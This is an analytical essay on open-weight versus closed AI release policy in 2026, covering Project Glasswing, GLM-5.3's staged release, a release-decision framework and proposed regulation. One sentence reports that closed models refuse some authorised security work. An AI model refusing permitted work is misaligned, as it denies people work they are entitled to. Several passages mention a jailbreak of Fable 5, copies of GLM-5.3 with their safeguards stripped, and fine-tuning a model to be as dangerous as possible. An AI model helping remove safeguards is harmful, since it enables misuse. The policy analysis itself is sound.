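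The American supply of open models has also been unreliable. Meta was the best-known champion of open weights for about three years, until its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed when it launched in April 2026, though chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. In August Meta resumed open releases with the Glimmer series. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta made these smaller models by distilling Muse Spark, and suggests that it was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Zuckerberg promised only "some" open models and that the planned open release was a version of Muse Spark 1.2, not the model itself.

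Each change followed Meta's commercial position, and users had no say. Their copies of Llama kept working, but open models' share of American business use fell from 19% to 11%, and Tully and colleagues think the lack of major new Llama releases contributed to the fall. A company that builds on open weights is safe from a sudden cut-off but still depends on someone being willing to publish the next model.

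### Who profits from openness

Nvidia is one of the strongest supporters of open models, and it profits from them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the largest closed labs are big Nvidia customers trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. Tom's Hardware adds that businesses running open models on their own servers have no such alternative. Gladstein writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the company to acquire Hugging Face, which would give the leading seller of AI chips control of the main website for sharing open models.

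Other supporters have their own reasons. Replit, which builds its programming service on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome downward pressure on prices. Cloud companies earn money from every model they host. Forlini suspects that OpenAI opposed a ban on Chinese models partly because it doesn't want the government to decide which models companies may offer.

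David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who study the politics of technology, argue that openness can entrench large firms. People who use open models still need chips, data centres and software tools that a few companies control, and those companies can adopt outsiders' improvements without paying for them. The cost of running Kimi K3 supports the first point, because nearly everyone who uses the full model pays to run it on Nvidia or AMD hardware. The price data complicate the argument, because open models take business from Anthropic and OpenAI and so can weaken some powerful companies while strengthening others.

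Truth on the Market cites Linux as proof that companies keep investing when a product becomes free, because they can make money from related products and services. Linux did become the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, but those businesses belong largely to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the same history also supports Widder, West and Whittaker's argument.

### Whether openness ends in state provision

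Dean Ball of OpenAI fears that open weights will concentrate power in the state. He expects free models to discourage private investment at the frontier. Governments would still want the technology, in his view, and would end up providing it as "digital public infrastructure", which he calls "full AI communism".

Truth on the Market answers that private companies and volunteers often supply free goods, such as open-source software. It adds that customers who value the frontier will keep paying for it, and that if they don't, this is ordinary competition. Artzi's point about costs weakens the first reply. Thousands of programmers can build Linux by each contributing a few hours, but their time can't replace the data centre that a training run needs. The second reply is stronger, and closed labs' large share of business spending suggests that many customers still pay.

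State-provided AI also needn't come from a single state or give governments total control. The Swiss model is public, and people who prefer Claude or Kimi can still use them. The danger Ball describes would arise if governments became the only organisations able to train frontier models and then decided who could use them.

The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that keeping models closed doesn't protect them from governments either. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* discusses Anthropic's legal dispute with the US Department of War and asks why any country would let a single American company, or the American government, control its access to such a powerful technology. A foreign hospital that relies on a closed American model depends on both the company and the US government. Open weights reduce that dependence for the current model, even if a state paid for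 its training.

### The charge against the closed labs

Critics say the closed labs' safety proposals protect their market. Frank names Anthropic as the main opponent of open models in the American industry. He warns that a licensing system, or a ban above some level of capability, would make the gap between open and closed models permanent. Truth on the Market argues that a ban would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat".

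The charge is strong against a ban, but Amodei calls a ban protectionist and ineffective and wants mandatory testing instead. Testing could still favour large companies. If tests cost, hypothetically, $10 million per model, a lab that spends billions on training could easily afford them, while a university might have to give up. Exempting weaker models or paying for the tests with public money would reduce this advantage, and whether a lab supports such measures would be some evidence of its motives.

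A company's motives don't show whether a danger is real. Anthropic would profit from rules against open models whether or not such models help people make weapons, just as Nvidia profits from open models whether or not they make the world safer. Their interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI models or chips, such as government testers and academic researchers.

Scott thinks the argument between the two camps hides what they agree on. In his reading, the open-weights letter of July 2026 would embed adaptable models throughout the economy, while the staff letter on pacing would let the few companies that build frontier models define the dangers and write the rules. Together the letters point to a two-tier system in which AI is used everywhere but a few companies control its most advanced forms. This description fits the evidence on training and hardware better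 than the evidence on use and modification, where open weights have given people real alternatives.

The open-weights letter asks the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, which would address the hardware problem directly. But Nvidia, Microsoft and other signatories sell that compute, so unless the public owned the machines, much of the government's money would go to companies that already dominate the market.

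## Release practices and rules tried between fully open and fully closed

A developer can compromise between wide access and central control by deciding who gets a dangerous capability first, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai each did in 2026. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed procedures and laws that would leave less of that decision to the developer.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

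Most partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, and more than 10,000 between them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were real and serious. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious.

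Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, so the share should have risen later. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access evidently helps most where paid staff can act on the results.

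The choice of partners caused resentment. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group, according to S&P Global, and GARP quotes a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes were worried about access. The Next Web reported that no European government had the model at first and that the White House spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. CEPA blames the EU's AI Act for Europe's lack of access, arguing that a model with such hacking skills would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny under it. The Act may have contributed, but the White House's resistance suggests that it wasn't the only obstacle.

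On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). CPO Magazine reports that they included the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. About ten days later, access became uncertain again because the US export order that followed the jailbreak of Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, the restricted model released alongside it. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies return to Mythos 5 first. Defenders abroad therefore depended on the US government as well as Anthropic for access.

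The length of the head start depends on when attackers could get a similar model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights two weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, it wrote complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, though Baptista and Chen report that, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for the newer Mythos 5. If a model counts as similar when it matches Mythos Preview, the first partners had a head start of about 20 weeks and the June group about 12. By that standard, the first open model arrived less than three months after Anthropic said, on 2 June, that it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

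### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners first and held back the weights while it finished its safety tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

The partners had exclusive access only briefly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* shows that Z.ai was already selling the model by subscription, from $18 a month, before it released the weights. The delay mainly meant that the public used GLM-5.3 behind Z.ai's filters for two weeks before anyone could run it without them. Going by Anthropic's average, a maintainer needs about that long to fix one serious flaw, which leaves no time to find the flaw first or to get the fix to users.

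Much of the defensive work came earlier. Axios reported that on launch day Z.ai opened a site listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of them serious. The site is evidence that an open developer can look for flaws before it publishes, but weaker evidence that two weeks is long enough to repair them.

After Z.ai released the weights, it could enforce verification only on its own service. Copies without the restrictions appeared within days, giving unverified users access to the reserved functions. The release also let small security teams that would never have been invited to join Glasswing run the whole model. Few companies face a licensing obstacle, since noze reports that only firms with more than $10 billion in revenue need special permission.

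### Findings that nobody published

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the American government first and are withholding the methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

American agencies had already said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A day later, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it through classified channels and would not name the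 algorithms either (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw. They can switch to the existing post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, without knowing the attack. But maintainers who don't know which algorithm is weak can't tell what to replace first, and independent cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is.

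Outsiders cannot calculate the head start, because the companies say only that they made their discoveries in "recent months". The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement, and many organisations will take longer. Open-weight models trail public closed ones by about four months on average, and would probably take longer to match an unreleased model. Nobody has measured the lag in cryptographic research, but an open model could plausibly find the same weaknesses before most of the internet has switched.

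People without ties to the American government or its close allies learned about the weaknesses last. If the weaknesses allow practical attacks, the governments that heard first could also use them to read other people's messages. Withholding the method makes widespread misuse less likely, but it somewhat raises the risk that the few who know it will abuse it.

### A procedure for deciding

In each of these cases the developer improvised. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published a voluntary six-stage procedure for open-weight developers. Suppose a small company has trained a model called Heron that is good at both hacking and biology, and wants to publish it.

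1. **Risk identification.** The company lists the ways in which publication could lead to harm. Attackers could strip Heron's refusals and share the result, customers could weaken them by accident, and a flaw in Heron would spread to every product built on it. The framework leaves loss of control over AI off this list, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
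2. **Risk thresholds.** The company decides what it would consider unacceptable. A "red line" is an outcome that must not happen, and a "yellow line" is an early warning. To set them, it considers where people will run Heron, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning and how much harm society could absorb. The limit on capability has to be lower than for a closed model, since the company can't filter requests or ban users later.
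3. **Risk analysis.** The company attacks its own model, fine-tuning Heron to be as dangerous as possible, and gives outside auditors full access. It then compares the result with what people can already get. Suppose Heron adds little to GLM-5.3 in hacking but, once stripped, gives far better help with dangerous viruses than any available model.
4. **Risk evaluation.** The company puts Heron in a zone. Green means full release, and requires that even the stripped version be acceptably safe. Yellow means restricted or staged release, for example through an API or to vetted researchers. Red means that the company suspends the release. Heron's help with viruses crosses a red line, so the company keeps the weights.
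5. **Risk mitigation.** The company tries to lower the risk and then repeats the analysis. Filtering the virology out of Heron's training data would be the most durable fix, but it means training the model again. Suppose it does so and Heron moves to yellow. The company can now sell access while it decides whether the weights are safe to publish.
6. **Risk governance.** The company settles who signs off on a release, what it will disclose and how it will respond to incidents. Hosting platforms and firms that adapt Heron need similar arrangements of their own.

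A decision not to publish comes at the fourth stage, and a yellow rating can also keep the weights private for a time. If the company publishes Heron and later decides it belongs in red, it can only warn people and help them prepare.

Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" of the four considerations in the second stage and give no formula for combining them. Two honest companies could reach different answers about Heron, and the more optimistic one would publish, as in the unilateralist's curse. Each company also rates its own product. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which presents the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't say which zone it was in. Full publication fits only the green zone. Removing the model's safeguards cost a few thousand dollars at most and left a capable hacking tool, so an independent assessor might well have chosen yellow.

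*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a similar range of options but puts the burden of proof on the developer of an advanced model, who should publish it only with credible evidence that the risks can be kept down. Brooks, by contrast, favours publishing by default.

### Compulsory testing

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called for compulsory tests covering hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure, but says AI labs shouldn't set the threshold alone (*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026).

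The exemption would spare most small developers, though perhaps not those who improve other people's models. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench just by training the same model further. Because GLM-5.2's weights were public, another team could in principle have done much the same and crossed a threshold without training a model from scratch. A rule that left out such modifications would miss real dangers, but including them could leave a small team with a large bill for tests, which public funding would help to pay.

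Sacks, the presidential adviser, objects to any testing agency. According to Fortune (2026), he told critics on X that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that issue American driving licences, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". A month in a queue would use up a quarter of the roughly four-month lead over open models. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Without China's agreement, an American testing law would bind Chinese developers only if they wanted to do business in America.

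### The EU's AI Act

The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there if it puts such a model on the European market.

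CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that the legal text is mostly adequate and that enforcement is the problem. In January 2025 Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. CEPS wants the EU to put duties on the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That would make a dangerous model harder to find, though copies would remain on file-sharing networks. It also wants the EU's AI Office to test models' hacking skills itself instead of relying on what developers report.

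The EU AI Act's training threshold may miss some capable models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, so it could fall below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, apparently even without evaluating it, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. CMS also finds it unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer keeps off the European market but someone uses to attack European systems.

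A small open developer below the threshold has lighter duties than a closed competitor. Above it, a university consortium has the same duties as Google, and some are harder to meet with published weights because the developer can't see incidents on other people's machines. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code allows for this by placing more emphasis on safeguards before release and warnings to users.

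### The American debate

In the summer of 2026 American officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models and sanctioning Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A ban would have bound law-abiding American firms, including start-ups that build on Qwen or Kimi because they can't afford to train a model, but Moonshot and Z.ai could still have published their models and criminals could still have downloaded them. For this reason Amodei, who fears misuse, called a ban useless against it. A ban might have reduced Chinese labs' income from American hosts, but that concerns competition with China rather than safety.

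By December, attention had moved to laws covering all frontier developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Likely meaning for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Publication stays legal unless the regulator acts, and it would have to act before the weights are out |
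| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator decides at the last moment when a refusal can still work |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | A developer could owe damages for copies it can't watch, repair or switch off |

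Regulators can correct a mistaken approval only if the model is closed, so they may approve closed models readily and hesitate over open ones, even if the law treats both alike.

Liability could be the harshest of these measures for a small open developer, depending largely on whether courts held the original developer responsible after someone else had retrained the model. If they did, few universities could get insurance for a frontier release. Otherwise, the rule would have little effect on open models, because their worst uses mostly follow retraining. Placing evaluators inside companies would mainly burden large labs, but a training network spread across hundreds of volunteers has no office where an evaluator could work.

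None of the three could stop a lab in Beijing from publishing a model. At most, an American regulator could keep the model off American cloud services, which would hinder ordinary users more than a well-funded attacker. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, more than four times the average lag of open models behind closed ones.

### Whether the choice is a false one

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez argue that the debate offers a bad choice between powerful open models without adequate oversight and a few labs that control everything. They say open weights alone won't spread power, because few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, and that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are released. They also argue that regulation alone won't work while nearly everyone who understands frontier models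 works for the companies being regulated.

They propose a new kind of non-profit institution, with enough computing power and well-paid staff to work at the frontier. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund it permanently, so it wouldn't have to turn to investors as the labs did. It would train independent experts, advise lawmakers and share knowledge selectively. Outside researchers could study the inner workings of closed models on secure systems, under published rules about who gets access and when it can be revoked. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but doesn't approve it alone. They point out that independent scientists understood enough about nuclear weapons to challenge government policy without publishing bomb designs.

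The proposal would fix a weakness in Glasswing, where one company chose the defenders and the White House could overrule it. It would also provide a testing agency with staff who don't depend on the labs for their knowledge.

Supporters of open weights can object that under this arrangement the public would still need permission, only from a different body. A hospital or a dissident who wants a model that nobody can switch off gains nothing from a researcher's access to Claude. Mishcon de Reya, which itself favours tiered access, says that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do some authorised security work, because closed models refuse it. A government that funds the institution could also pressure it or cut its budget, even if the funding was meant to be permanent.

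People who fear proliferation have the opposite worry, that an institution doing frontier research is another place from which weights and methods could leak. If it advances capabilities as well as studying safety, as Asawa and Gonzalez want, it also becomes another competitor in the AI race. Asawa and Gonzalez could answer that it would have no shareholders pressing it to win, but OpenAI also began as a non-profit.

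Neither objection rules out a third path. A harder problem is that it works only if everyone near the frontier takes it. If Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a model that the new institution would have kept on a secure server, the arrangement stops protecting people. Asawa and Gonzalez leave the international question for another essay.
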